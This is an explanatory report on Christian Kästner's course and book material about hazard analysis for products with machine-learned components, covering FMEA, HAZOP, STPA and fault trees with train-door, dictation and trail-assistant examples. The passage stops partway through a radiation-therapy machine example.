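# Christian Kästner on hazard analysis for systems with machine-learned components

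## Why does Kästner analyse the whole system and not just the model?

Hazard analysis is a family of safety engineering methods for working out how a system could harm people, property or the environment. Engineers have long used these methods for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants. Christian Kästner, a software engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches developers to apply them to products that contain machine-learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer.

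Kästner wrote *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) for people who can train or prompt a model but have not yet turned one into a product. MIT Press published the book in April 2025, and it is also free online. It follows a Carnegie Mellon course that has run since autumn 2019. The spring 2026 course page, CMU's *Machine Learning in Production (17-445/17-645/17-745) / AI Engineering (11-695)* (2026), lists Claire Le Goues and Kästner as instructors and mentions a recent revision towards risk management and AI agents. Colleagues have contributed much of the teaching material. For example, Kaestner credits slides to Eunsuk Kang in *Safety*, a 2020 lecture.

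### A component that will sometimes be wrong

Kästner asks developers to treat a model as an unreliable component, meaning that any of its outputs may be wrong for reasons nobody can predict. One reason is that models lack a meaningful specification. A programmer who writes a function to compute tax deductions can point to the passage of the tax code that defines the right answer, and a colleague can test the function against it. Kästner contrasts this with a function that should return the text spoken in an audio file. Its one-line description states the task but does not define which transcripts count as correct or how many wrong words are too many. Developers use machine learning where they cannot write the rule down. They can measure how often the model does well on test data, but they have to expect some wrong answers from the start. Kästner treats this situation as partly familiar,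 since formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too and engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts.

Developers also cannot list all of a model's mistakes in advance. In *Planning for Mistakes*, the book's seventh chapter, Kästner describes some known causes. Image classifiers have labelled dogs in snow as wolves and missed cows on beaches because each animal usually appeared against a particular background in the training photographs. A train's camera model may detect adults on the track but miss children or unicyclists if the training data contained none. Knowing about such causes helps a team write tests and collect better data, but it does not give the team a complete list of mistakes, and Kästner advises against planning as though it could.

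Accuracy figures also mislead, because they make errors look random. Steel axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can reason with probabilities and rely on a spare. But models mostly give the same output for the same input, and models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Kästner's example is an obstacle detector with an average accuracy of 99.99 percent that consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

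A small calculation, which is not in the book, shows how both can be true. Suppose a million people pass the camera, a hundred of them in wheelchairs, and the model misses exactly those hundred. The model is 99.99 percent accurate, but it never detects a wheelchair user. If a second copy of the model were added as a backup and its errors were independent of the first's, both would miss the same person about once in a hundred million cases. But the second copy makes the same errors as the first, so it misses the same hundred people and the backup doesn't improve detection.

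Accuracy percentages are even less reliable when there are attackers, since someone who crafts the inputs can get mostly wrong predictions from a model that did very well in testing. Confidence scores help only partly. Kästner allows that calibration, which adjusts the scores until they match the actual rate of correct predictions on average, may permit some careful reasoning with probabilities, but he still advises designers to plan as if any prediction may be wrong. He offers this as a "good mental model" for design, so a low measured error rate does not refute it.

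### Why a more reliable model may not make a safer system

In the book's chapter *Safety*, Kästner argues that making a model wrong less often improves reliability, which is a different property from safety. Reliability is the absence of defects, meaning that a component does what its specification requires. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. A system is safe if it prevents accidents, which in practice means keeping their risk acceptably low, because hardly any system can rule them out.

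Kästner uses an example from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, to show how safety differs from reliability. Thicker walls make a tank of pressurized flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure, and the explosion may do more harm. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high prevents the pressure from reaching that level, even if the walls are thinner and less reliable.

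The analogy makes the software case look a little easier than it is. Pressure is easy to measure, but usually nothing about a wrong prediction shows that it is wrong. Kästner concedes that a developer who could directly detect wrong predictions might not need the model. Designers therefore look for indirect signals. If a model controls a train's speed, a separate safety controller can use a gyro sensor to detect that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve, and then brake. The approach works only as well as the signals that designers can find outside the model, and these will be better for some products than for others.

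A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Accidents also come from unforeseen interactions between components that each work as specified, from false assumptions, and from use outside the conditions the designers had in mind. Kästner describes the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw in 1993. The plane's software had to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, while the plane was in the air. The software could not observe this directly, so the designers had it treat the plane as on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown. The software blocked the reversers as specified, as more reliable software would also have done, and the plane overran the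 runway.

Kästner counts model accuracy and model robustness as reliability too, and he complains that people in industry, government and universities often discuss robustness as if it were the whole of safety. Robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the prediction. The usual worry is a traffic-sign model that recognises a stop sign until someone puts a few stickers on it, or until fog or a tilted camera alters the image. Kästner states the condition as follows:

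∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, x and x′ are two inputs, d measures the distance between them, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance that matters. In words, all inputs within distance ε of x get the same prediction as x. Choosing d is the hard part, because blur from rain, low contrast and rotation each need their own measure of distance, and a model may be stable under one but not another.

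No model that gives more than one answer is robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two answers. If someone changed a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign in steps smaller than ε, and the model were robust at every step, its prediction would never change. Engineers therefore check robustness for one input at a time, while the system is running. If nearby inputs get different predictions, the system can switch to a backup or prompt a human. Kästner grants that this is useful in a safe design, though the check often takes as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions.

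The condition doesn't test whether a prediction is right. It compares predictions only with one another, so a model that answered "stop sign" to every picture would satisfy it. Accuracy does measure whether predictions are right, and raising it reduces the number of occasions for an accident. But neither property affects what the vehicle does after a wrong prediction, and that decides whether anybody gets hurt.

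Kästner also thinks models are unlikely to become so reliable that developers can stop worrying about their mistakes. He made this forecast in a chapter last updated in June 2024, and models have become much more capable since. His case for system design can still hold if models improve a good deal, because it requires only a few remaining mistakes in places where an accident would be serious. He even suggests that teams might deliberately inject wrong predictions into a running product, so that nobody relies on the model being right.

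### Accidents, hazards and root causes

Kästner defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that causes harm. He counts stress, financial loss and pollution as harm, along with injury and property damage, so safety engineering also applies to a social media feed or a malfunctioning smart alarm. A hazard is a condition of the system that is necessary for an accident but not sufficient to cause one.

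Kästner's example is a delivery robot that drives on the sidewalk. The hazard is the robot going too fast while not recognising pedestrians, which becomes an accident if the robot hits somebody. Root causes are the basic events that cause a hazard or contribute to it. Here the pedestrian-detection model may have made a wrong prediction, but the robot may also have misjudged the right speed for the road conditions, the speed controller may have a bug, or the brakes may have failed. Often several of these causes combine. A team that works only on the pedestrian model won't fix faults in the brakes or the controller.

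Kästner holds that neither software nor a model can be unsafe by itself. Harm occurs only when their output affects the world, for example when a controller accelerates a vehicle or a physician follows a program's suggestion of an unsafe radiation treatment. Someone who examines only the model can't see how its output would lead to harm.

Safety engineering, as he presents it, typically takes four steps:

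1. Identify the relevant hazards and the safety requirements.
2. Identify the potential root causes of each hazard.
3. Develop a mitigation for each hazard: a design change that prevents it, makes it less likely or reduces its harm.
4. Provide evidence that the team has implemented the mitigations properly and that they work, for instance in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

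### The doors of a driverless train

Kästner works through much of this using a driverless light railway like London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run trains without drivers since 1987. The door system is a teaching example, not a description of the real Docklands doors. In it, a vision model uses camera images to determine whether a person is in the doorway. A pressure sensor in the door provides a second check, which can overrule the vision-based control, and door software processes the sensor's signal. A human operator can also deactivate the safety systems with a manual override, which helps when the model wrongly reports a person in the doorway and the train cannot leave.

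To analyse such a system, developers have to separate statements about the world from statements about the software. Kästner takes this distinction from Michael Jackson, a requirements engineering researcher, and explains it with a smartwatch that detects falls. The distinction also applies to the doors, though the wording of the specification below is an adaptation, not Kästner's own.

The requirement (REQ) is what must hold in the world: the doors do not trap a passenger. The specification (SPEC) is what the software must do, in terms of its inputs and outputs alone. For example, it must not send the command to close while the model's output is "person" or the pressure signal is above a set level. The assumptions (ASM) connect the two. Kästner names a pair of them for the doors: that the light is good enough for the camera, and that operators are very careful with the override. He writes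 the relation as

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

which means that if the assumptions are true and the software meets its specification, the requirement must hold. In Warsaw the software met its specification and an assumption was false. Kästner regards false assumptions as a much more pressing problem than coding errors in almost all discussions of safety, although engineers give most of their attention to the coding errors.

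The formula also shows where a model causes trouble. "Output 'person' whenever a person is in the doorway" is not a specification for the model, because it refers to the world and the model receives only image data. Nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels, which is why the developers trained a model. They therefore lack a premise they need to derive the requirement, and the rest of the door system has to make up for it, which is why it includes a pressure sensor.

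Developers can search such a design for hazards in two directions. What Kästner calls "forward analysis" starts from a possible mistake, usually in one component, and traces its effects. The vision model can miss a person in the doorway, and the door may then close on them. It can also report a person who isn't there, which keeps the train in the station and makes it late. Analysts trace the effects of sensor faults and wrong assumptions in the same way. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) and HAZOP (hazard and operability study) are both forward methods.

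Backward analysis starts from a harmful outcome, real or imagined, and traces what could have led to it. Fault trees serve this purpose, while STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. Working back from a trapped passenger, an analyst will find the broken camera, the poor light and the failed pressure sensor, but also the operator who used the override. An analyst who only followed the vision model's errors forward could miss the operator's override, because it can trap a passenger even when the model is working perfectly.

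Kästner therefore suggests combining the directions, for example by finding a hazard through the model's possible errors and then asking what else could lead to it. Teams can work backward from outcomes described in accident reports from similar systems, and forward from mistakes listed in published classifications of model errors. He does not promise that any of these techniques will find every hazard, and he does not think they can replace people who know the railway.

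## How are hazards found before anything has gone wrong?

Before an accident has happened, developers have to decide which harmful outcomes to worry about. A fault tree doesn't help with this, because it works backward from an outcome the analyst has already identified.

When software does harm, its makers often say that nobody could have anticipated it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that this only means nobody did anticipate it, and that in many cases developers could have prevented the problem if they had foreseen it. In the Fall 2025 lecture *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner and Bogdan Vasilescu describe hazard analysis as essentially "structured brainstorming". The description is fair, because FMEA, HAZOP and STPA give a team an order in which to ask questions but leave the team to find the answers.

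### FMEA: one component at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis begins with a list of the system's components. For each component, analysts write down its failure modes, the ways it can fail. They work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system, how to detect it, and what design change would help. They record this in a table with one row per failure mode, often with columns for possible causes and a numerical severity rating. For a model, analysts can always start with the possibility that its prediction may be wrong.

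The door rows below come from Kästner's book chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, except for the detection entries, which this report adds. The car rows come from the 2020 lecture *Safety*. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| System | Component | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors | Vision model | Misses a person in the doorway | Door may close on the person | Pressure sensor | Pressure sensor overrules the model |
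| Train doors | Vision model | Sees a person who is not there | Train cannot leave | Operator sees an empty doorway | Manual override |
| Car | Perception | Fails to detect an object | Risk of collision | Human operator, if present | Secondary classifier |
| Car | Perception | Detects an object but misclassifies it | Risk of collision | Human operator, if present | Secondary classifier |
| Car | Lidar sensor | Mechanical failure | Car cannot detect objects | Monitor | Switch to manual control |

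Lidar failure is the easy case in the table because a monitor can detect that a sensor has stopped working. But a model that misses a pedestrian keeps producing ordinary-looking output, and in the 2020 table only a human operator could notice the mistake. Eunsuk Kang revised the table for the 2022 version of *Safety*. The revised table lists the second model as a way to detect a missed object and low model confidence as a way to detect a misclassified one. The mitigation is to slow down or switch to manual mode.

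The revision makes more sense, because a second model does not by itself stop a car. But both new signals are weak, since the second model may miss the same object and a confident model can still be wrong. The detection column is usually the hardest to fill in for a learned component.

"Wrong prediction" is often too coarse to be a useful failure mode. Kästner's example is an email program that suggests replies. A suggestion may be off topic, incomprehensible, misspelled, impolite, offensive or gender biased, or it may take too long to compute. These failures do different kinds of harm and need different remedies. A list of banned words will stop some offensive replies but won't stop a polite reply that accepts the wrong meeting. If a suggestion is slow, the program can show the email without it.

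Analysts can start such lists from the common mistakes that researchers have already classified in object detection, pedestrian detection and some language tasks. Kästner and Vasilescu warn that it may not always be possible to break "wrong prediction" down further. The email example suggests that a team can at least describe the ways an output can be bad, even when it does not know why the model would produce one.

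The main weakness of FMEA is that it considers component failures one at a time. In the door system, the row for the vision model lists the pressure sensor as its protection, and a row for the pressure sensor could list the vision model. Each row looks fine, but no row covers both failing at once. FMEA is also poor at anticipating accidents in which no component fails, like the Warsaw landing, unless the analysts list the designers' assumptions alongside the components and ask what happens when one is false. The 2025 slides tell students to include failed assumptions.

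### HAZOP: guidewords for imagining failures

A team doing FMEA still has to think of the failure modes. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which came out of the chemical process industry in the 1970s, helps the team do this. The team combines each component or intermediate result with a fixed set of guidewords. Each combination suggests a possible deviation from what the designers intended, and the team asks whether that deviation could create a hazard.

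The common guidewords are NO OR NOT (the intended thing does not happen), MORE and LESS (a change in quantity), AS WELL AS (something extra happens), PART OF (only some of the intended thing happens), REVERSE (the logical opposite happens), OTHER THAN or INSTEAD (something else entirely happens), EARLY and LATE (by the clock), and BEFORE and AFTER (in the order of events).

The course's standard example is a car's emergency braking system, which must apply a maximum braking command:

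- NO OR NOT: it generates no braking command.
- LESS: it applies less than maximum braking.
- LATE: it applies maximum braking after a delay of two seconds.
- REVERSE: it generates an acceleration command.
- BEFORE: it applies maximum braking before it has detected a possible crash.

Most people would think of the first deviation without help. The last is easier to overlook because the brakes work, but a car that stops hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

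Kästner acknowledges that some guidewords are hard to apply and need creative interpretation. He wonders, for example, what the reverse of detecting an obstacle would be. He applies the guidewords to the model's output and also to training data, camera inputs, the training pipeline and the monitoring system, which raises questions about wrong labels, delayed images or missing monitoring. Once the team has listed the deviations, it can use FMEA to work out their effects.

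Analysts use HAZOP to look for deviations from a system's intended behavior, which is harder to state for a vision model than for emergency braking. The course's perception exercises therefore start with the question of what the specification is. An answer that describes the real world, such as that the model should report every person in the doorway, is enough for finding deviations.

Kästner's teaching material adds five guidewords for machine learning: WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED and INCAPABLE. The guidewords come from *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), in which Qi, Conmy and colleagues studied an underwater robot that uses cameras and an object-detection model to find its dock. They applied HAZOP at three levels: the whole robot, the process of building the model, and the inside of the model.

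The five words have narrower meanings in that paper than they seem to in a lecture list. WRONG means a wrong setting or data value. INVALID means an invalid value or data flow, possibly one that conflicts with another component. INCOMPLETE means incomplete data values, PERTURBED means data that an outside attacker has altered, and INCAPABLE means data that nobody can label. So the words mostly help a team look for problems in data and development. Qi and colleagues call these problems "latent hazards" because a badly labelled picture harms nobody until a robot acts on what the model learned from it.

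The guideword WRONG, applied to a model's output, is no more specific than "wrong prediction", and the older guidewords are more useful. Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guidewords is quite subjective, because two experts may reach the same cause through different words. They demonstrated their guidewords on the robot but did not test whether they help analysts find more hazards.

### Medical dictation as a worked example

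One version of the *Safety* lecture has a robustness exercise about a transcription service that doctors use to dictate diagnoses and prescriptions. Students discuss the safety concerns, the deviations that worry them, and how to make the overall system more robust. The exercise does not call for HAZOP, but HAZOP's guidewords suit it. The illustrative answers below do not come from the course.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible harm |
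|---|---|---|
| NO | The transcript omits a drug that the doctor dictated | The patient goes untreated |
| MORE | "Fifteen milligrams" becomes "fifty" | Overdose |
| PART OF | "Do not give penicillin" loses its "not" | Allergic reaction |
| AS WELL AS | The transcript includes a remark about another patient | Wrong treatment, loss of privacy |
| OTHER THAN | The name of a similar-sounding drug appears | Wrong treatment |
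| LATE | The transcript arrives after a nurse has given the next dose | The patient gets the old dose |
| INCAPABLE | Labellers could not transcribe recordings of some accents, so the training data lacks them | More errors for some doctors |

An accuracy test would count the lost "not" as a single missing word, the same as a lost "the". The table also shows that one safeguard is not enough. A check against the usual dose range might catch the fifty milligrams, if fifty is outside the range for that drug. It would not catch the missing "not" or a plausible dose of the wrong drug. For those, the doctor probably has to read the transcript before anyone acts on it, and may not read carefully after two hundred correct transcripts.

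According to the course slides, HAZOP is easy to use but can be labour-intensive, and it relies on the engineer's judgement. With eleven common guidewords and five for machine learning, a system with ten components has 160 combinations to consider, many of which make no sense. The engineer has to decide which ones do, and one who has never worked on a hospital ward may not see why the guideword LATE matters.

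### STPA: starting from what people could lose

FMEA and HAZOP start with the parts of the system, so they may miss people who have little to do with any particular part. For example, someone listing the failure modes of a door sensor is unlikely to think about the residents beside the track. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the people the system could affect.

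Kästner's course has moved towards STPA. The book chapter *Planning for Mistakes* teaches fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. The Fall 2025 lecture of the same name includes STPA and fault trees in its learning goals and leaves FMEA and HAZOP to bonus slides at the end. Kästner's spring 2026 schedule still has a lecture of that name on 26 January, linked to the same chapter, but doesn't list the methods it covers, so the 2025 slides are better evidence of the change.

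Kästner and Vasilescu teach only the first part of STPA. Students list the stakeholders, including indirect ones, and what each values. They turn each value into a loss, write a requirement that would prevent the loss, and look for reasons why the system might violate the requirement. For the train, the stakeholders include passengers, operators, the city government, and people who live near the tracks. A passenger who values fast travel can lose time and be late for work, so one requirement is that the train leave on time. Students are advised to explore widely and then concentrate on the more severe problems.

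The full method has four steps, which Hong and colleagues describe as follows:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. From the stakeholders' losses, analysts derive hazards, and they turn each hazard around into a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent it.
2. Model the control structure. A controller is anything that enforces a constraint. It may be a software safeguard, but also a human supervisor, a training programme or a government regulation. Each constraint the team wants to enforce needs at least one.
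3. Identify unsafe control actions. For every action a controller can take, analysts ask whether a hazard could arise if the action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. The team then changes or adds controllers and repeats the analysis.

The manual override on the train doors, an example not taken from the paper, shows what the third step can add. Suppose an operator uses it after a false report of a person in the doorway. The word "prolonged" leads the analyst to ask what happens if the override stays on. The doors would then close without protection at the next station, even though no component had failed.

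An STPA analysis gets large quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a system with only five components and twenty control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Makers of vehicles may accept that amount of work. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, found that autonomous vehicles were the most common subject. A small team building a phone app is much less likely to do that much analysis.

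### The trail-recommendation study

Hong and colleagues wanted to see whether a language model could reduce the work of STPA enough to make it practical for ordinary software. They chose a seemingly harmless product, an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. It consists of little more than written instructions to a language model and a connection to a trail database. As far as they knew, it had no controllers beyond those instructions and ChatGPT's own safeguards.

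With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they listed 20 stakeholders, including trail management organisations and local businesses. They derived 145 losses from the stakeholders' values, and 1,159 hazards from those losses. The hazard step took the model a few minutes and cost under $2. The model also helped merge the hazards into 50 distinct ones, with people supervising how finely to divide them. Each distinct hazard replaced about 23 raw ones on average, so the large initial count reflects repetition more than thoroughness.

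Some of the results were still useful. The researchers write that without a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated the hazard that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Other results are less convincing. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing control, and it is hard to say who would be hurt. The team then designed controllers for just three of the 50 hazards, and the one most likely to injure a hiker was not among them. The three were poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent.

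The later steps did improve the design. The researchers had planned a monitoring dashboard, but when they examined it, they saw that nothing ensured an operator would look at it, or keep looking after too many false alarms. So they added automated alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. A team looking only at the model's accuracy would have had no reason to make these sensible changes.

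The study is a single illustration, and no second team analysed the same assistant by ordinary brainstorming, so nobody knows how many of the 50 hazards an experienced developer would have listed in an afternoon. The researchers present the work as a position paper. They worry that developers may let the language model do the whole analysis, when developers themselves need to judge severity, set the focus and think beyond its suggestions. They also worry that easier tools may lead people without safety training to do a more superficial analysis.

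In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same first steps to a calendar agent.

### Can a language model do the analysis well?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested the quality of the suggestions more directly. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking controls, along with losses and hazards from the *STPA Handbook*, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found about half or less of such output correct.

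The figure of 49 out of 50 is too high. The handbook's hazards include some from other systems, and 22 of the scenarios were about those. The judges accepted one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data, even though the analysis was of aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data and that their test was very small. They measured how many of the suggestions were good but not how many hazards the model missed, which matters more for safety.

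Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, treat the analysis tool as needing its own hazard analysis. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may also fail to record which prompt and model produced a result. To address these problems, they move some of the work from the language model to ordinary code, which creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must either fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply. The tool will not export a finished report that fails its automatic checks unless an engineer gives a written reason.

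The slots keep a model from skipping a combination, but they can't help if the control structure is missing a controller. The choice of model also matters. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models found all eight rules that Tetteh and colleagues had written to govern it, while a weaker pair found three. Across models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so the 2025 results probably understate how good the suggestions would be today. A language model seems a good way to get a long first list, but analysts still need to look for what it missed.

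### Which hazards come first

A team with fifty hazards, or even ten, has to choose which to address first. Kästner and Vasilescu tell students to judge the severity and likelihood of each risk and to begin with those that are very severe or very frequent. A risk needs to meet only one of these criteria. If a team instead multiplied severity by likelihood, a rare fatal accident could rank below a daily nuisance. Kästner and Vasilescu also advise bringing more people into the discussion when a team sets these priorities.

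With a learned component, severity is usually easier to judge than likelihood. People who know trains can say what a closing door can do to a passenger. It is much harder to estimate how often the model will fail to detect a passenger, because its mistakes in use may differ from its mistakes in testing and may change from month to month. Monitoring the running product gives a better estimate, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

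Averages make this worse. A team that used the obstacle detector's overall error rate would rate a collision as very unlikely, although the detector will almost certainly miss any wheelchair user on the track. A team therefore has to estimate the likelihood separately for each group a failure could harm, and the list of stakeholders from STPA is a reasonable place to find those groups.

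## How does a fault tree show what to build around a model?

Once a team has chosen a harm to prevent, it has to work out what could cause that harm and what would stop it. Kästner teaches fault tree analysis (FTA) for this. A fault tree is a diagram with one harmful event at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen to produce the event above them, while any one of the events joined by an OR gate is enough. Events that the analyst doesn't break down further are called basic events.

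Engineers often draw fault trees after an accident to find out what would have prevented it. Kästner also uses them on designs that have not failed.

### The trapped passenger

In the book chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner's fault tree for the train doors starts with the top event that the door traps a passenger, which violates a requirement on the whole system. The vision model missing a person would be unsuitable as the top event, because it is one component's mistake and harms nobody if the pressure sensor then stops the door.

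The door can trap somebody only if a person is in the doorway and the protection fails. The protection fails if an operator switches it off with the manual override, or if the vision system and the pressure sensor both fail. The vision system and the sensor can each fail for several reasons. The outline below is based on Kästner's description and is not a copy of his diagram.

- **AND:** the door traps a passenger
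  - A person is in the doorway
  - **OR:** the protection fails
    - An operator uses the manual override
    - **AND:** both safeguards fail
      - **OR:** the vision system misses the person
        - The model makes a wrong prediction
        - The camera is defective
        - The light near the door is bad
      - **OR:** the pressure check fails
        - The sensor malfunctions
        - The software that reads the sensor crashes

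Kästner advises looking for causes among both unmet specifications, such as the software crash, and false assumptions, such as that the light will be good or that people will use the override carefully. An analyst can easily leave out false assumptions because they don't involve a broken part.

An analyst could break "bad light" down further, into a failed lamp or low sun. Kästner recommends against doing this with the model's wrong prediction. People can speculate about why a model made a mistake but can rarely say precisely, so he usually leaves the wrong prediction as a basic event. In the Fall 2025 slides for *Planning for Mistakes*, he and Vasilescu write that the "reasons barely matter". That seems a little too strong. If the model mostly fails in the dark, a second camera is a poor backup, and the team needs to know that before buying one.

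### What has to go wrong together

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the failure. Kästner gives one example for the doors, and the rest follow from his description:

1. Person in doorway, manual override
2. Person in doorway, wrong prediction, sensor malfunction
3. Person in doorway, wrong prediction, software crash
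4. Person in doorway, defective camera, sensor malfunction
5. Person in doorway, defective camera, software crash
6. Person in doorway, bad light, sensor malfunction
7. Person in doorway, bad light, software crash

Designers can now look for ways to add events to these combinations or eliminate them. The pressure sensor already adds an event, since without it a wrong prediction and a person in the doorway would be enough. Kästner suggests keeping the door open when the software reading the sensor stops responding, which removes the crash as a cause. He also suggests adding a second pressure sensor, so that both sensors would have to malfunction. The counts in this table are worked out from his description.

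| Design | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Vision system and override only | Four sets of two events |
| Pressure sensor added (the book's starting design) | One set of two events, six of three |
| Door also stays open after a software crash | One set of two events, three of three |
| Second pressure sensor also added | One set of two events, three of four |

The team needs both changes. If it added the second sensor but the same software read both sensors, a crash would still disable them together, and the three combinations that include a crash would be as short as before. This tree also doesn't show that keeping the door open prevents the train from leaving the station.

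None of these changes affects the manual override, which is still the path to harm with the fewest events. The railway can't remove it, because trains need it after false reports. Requiring a second operator to confirm each override would add an event to that path, but it would also lengthen delays. Notes beside the tree in the 2025 slides suggest that some risk may have to remain, and that legal threats, presumably against the operator, might reduce it.

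### Why the course leaves out the probabilities

Analysts can also use a fault tree to estimate the probability of its top event. They estimate the probability of each basic event, then combine the estimates through the gates. If the events are independent, they multiply the probabilities under an AND gate. Kästner and Vasilescu mention this method but tell students, "we won't ask you to do this," and then ask why it is especially hard for software. According to the book, it is hard because neither software nor models fail at random.

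Suppose, as an invented example, that the door's model misses one person in 10,000 and the pressure sensor fails one time in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one trapped passenger for every ten million people in a closing doorway, ignoring the override.

But suppose this model, like Kästner's obstacle detector, always misses wheelchair users, and that they make up one in 10,000 of the people in the doorway and account for all the misses. Only the pressure sensor protects them, so each faces a risk of one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

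The average over all passengers is still correct in that case. It would be wrong if the sensor also missed wheelchair users, perhaps because it sits too high to touch a wheelchair's footrest. The door would then trap every wheelchair user in its way, and the average risk would be one in 10,000, a thousand times what the multiplication gave.

A later version of the *Safety* lecture includes a 2019 post in which Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, wrote that a food-delivery robot had trapped her on Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh. It is unclear from the post whether the robot failed to detect her or detected her and stopped in the wrong place.

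Leaving out the numbers doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because counting events also requires assuming that they are independent. A second pressure sensor adds an event to the cut set, but if neither sensor can detect a thin coat strap, the second fails whenever the first does, and the passenger is no safer.

### Adding an event

Kästner observes that designers add events to a cut set more often than they remove them. One way to add an event is to build a guardrail, which limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. On automated railways, fences keep most obstacles off the track, and platform screen doors open only when a train is in the station. Another example from the course is a smart toaster with a maximum toasting time and a thermal fuse. A guardrail like the fuse has the considerable advantage that it does not have to detect that the model was wrong.

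Other designs, such as the doer-checker pattern, do depend on detection. In this pattern, one component acts and a simpler, more trustworthy one can overrule it. The course's example is a car whose learned controller does not account for a slippery patch of road and steers unsafely. A checker detects that the car is leaving its lane and substitutes a safe steering command. Kästner lists the door's pressure sensor as both a guardrail and a checker, so the categories overlap. Speaker notes in the spring 2024 slides for *Planning for Mistakes*, by Le Goues and Kästner, describe the useful signal in the door example as the vision system detecting no obstacle while the door sensor detects resistance.

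After detecting a failure, a system can also keep operating with reduced functionality. A train that loses its lidar might continue on cameras alone, driving more slowly and keeping a greater distance from obstacles.

Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that one can take over from another or the system can compare their outputs. In lane assist, for example, the requirement is that the car must not veer out of its lane. The software has to identify the lane markings and send correct steering commands. The designers assume that the sensors are accurate, that the driver responds to warnings and that the steering wheel works. In the 2022 lecture *Requirements and Risks II*, Kang adds an infrared sensor to the design. Both sensors now have to fail for sensor failure to cause a violation, so the corresponding minimal cut set gains an event. But the car can still veer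 out of its lane because the driver ignores a warning or the controller sends the wrong steering command. Snow over the markings might also make both sensors fail at once.

Redundancy is weakest when the duplicates are software, including models. In the 2021 lecture *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, Kang points out that independence is hard to achieve even when different teams write the programs. Kästner therefore prefers different kinds of evidence, such as radar, lidar, a thermal camera and a map, but the extra sensors cost money and the onboard computers may have little spare capacity.

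### People as safeguards

A team can also have a person intervene before a prediction causes harm. Kästner borrows three arrangements from Geoff Hulten, who wrote a book on building intelligent systems. The system can act by itself, prompt a person to decide, or just display information. A train could close its doors automatically, ask an operator to confirm before it departs, or highlight passengers near the doors on the operator's screen. It could also combine these, for instance by calling a remote operator only when an obstacle has not moved for twenty seconds.

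If a person checks the model, the fault tree gains the event "and the operator does not notice", which may be very likely. People who get too many prompts start clicking them away, and Kästner warns that people with such attention problems are often poor monitors of machines. The 2020 *Safety* lecture discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking down at her phone for more than a third of her time in the car. Uber had recently cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one. Kang's lectures also raise the suspicion that a company may keep a human in the loop only to protect itself from liability.

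People can reverse some of a model's mistakes if they have time. Someone can reset a smart thermostat or return unwanted clothes, and a seller whom a fraud detector has blocked can appeal to a human reviewer. The wrong prediction still happens, but it causes lasting harm only if nobody undoes its effect. Letting people undo mistakes takes little effort and works well for small harms, but Kästner notes that a railway can repair a train after a collision and can't undo a death.

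### Removing an event by isolation

The *Safety* lecture gives an example without machine learning, in which a radiation therapy machine must insert a beam block if someone opens the door during treatment. In the existing design, the signal from the door passes through an event handler, software that relays messages between components. The handler came from a company that has since gone bankrupt, and its source code is missing. The system also logs events, and the logging may produce an error when the disk is full. Unimportant tasks use the same handler and log.

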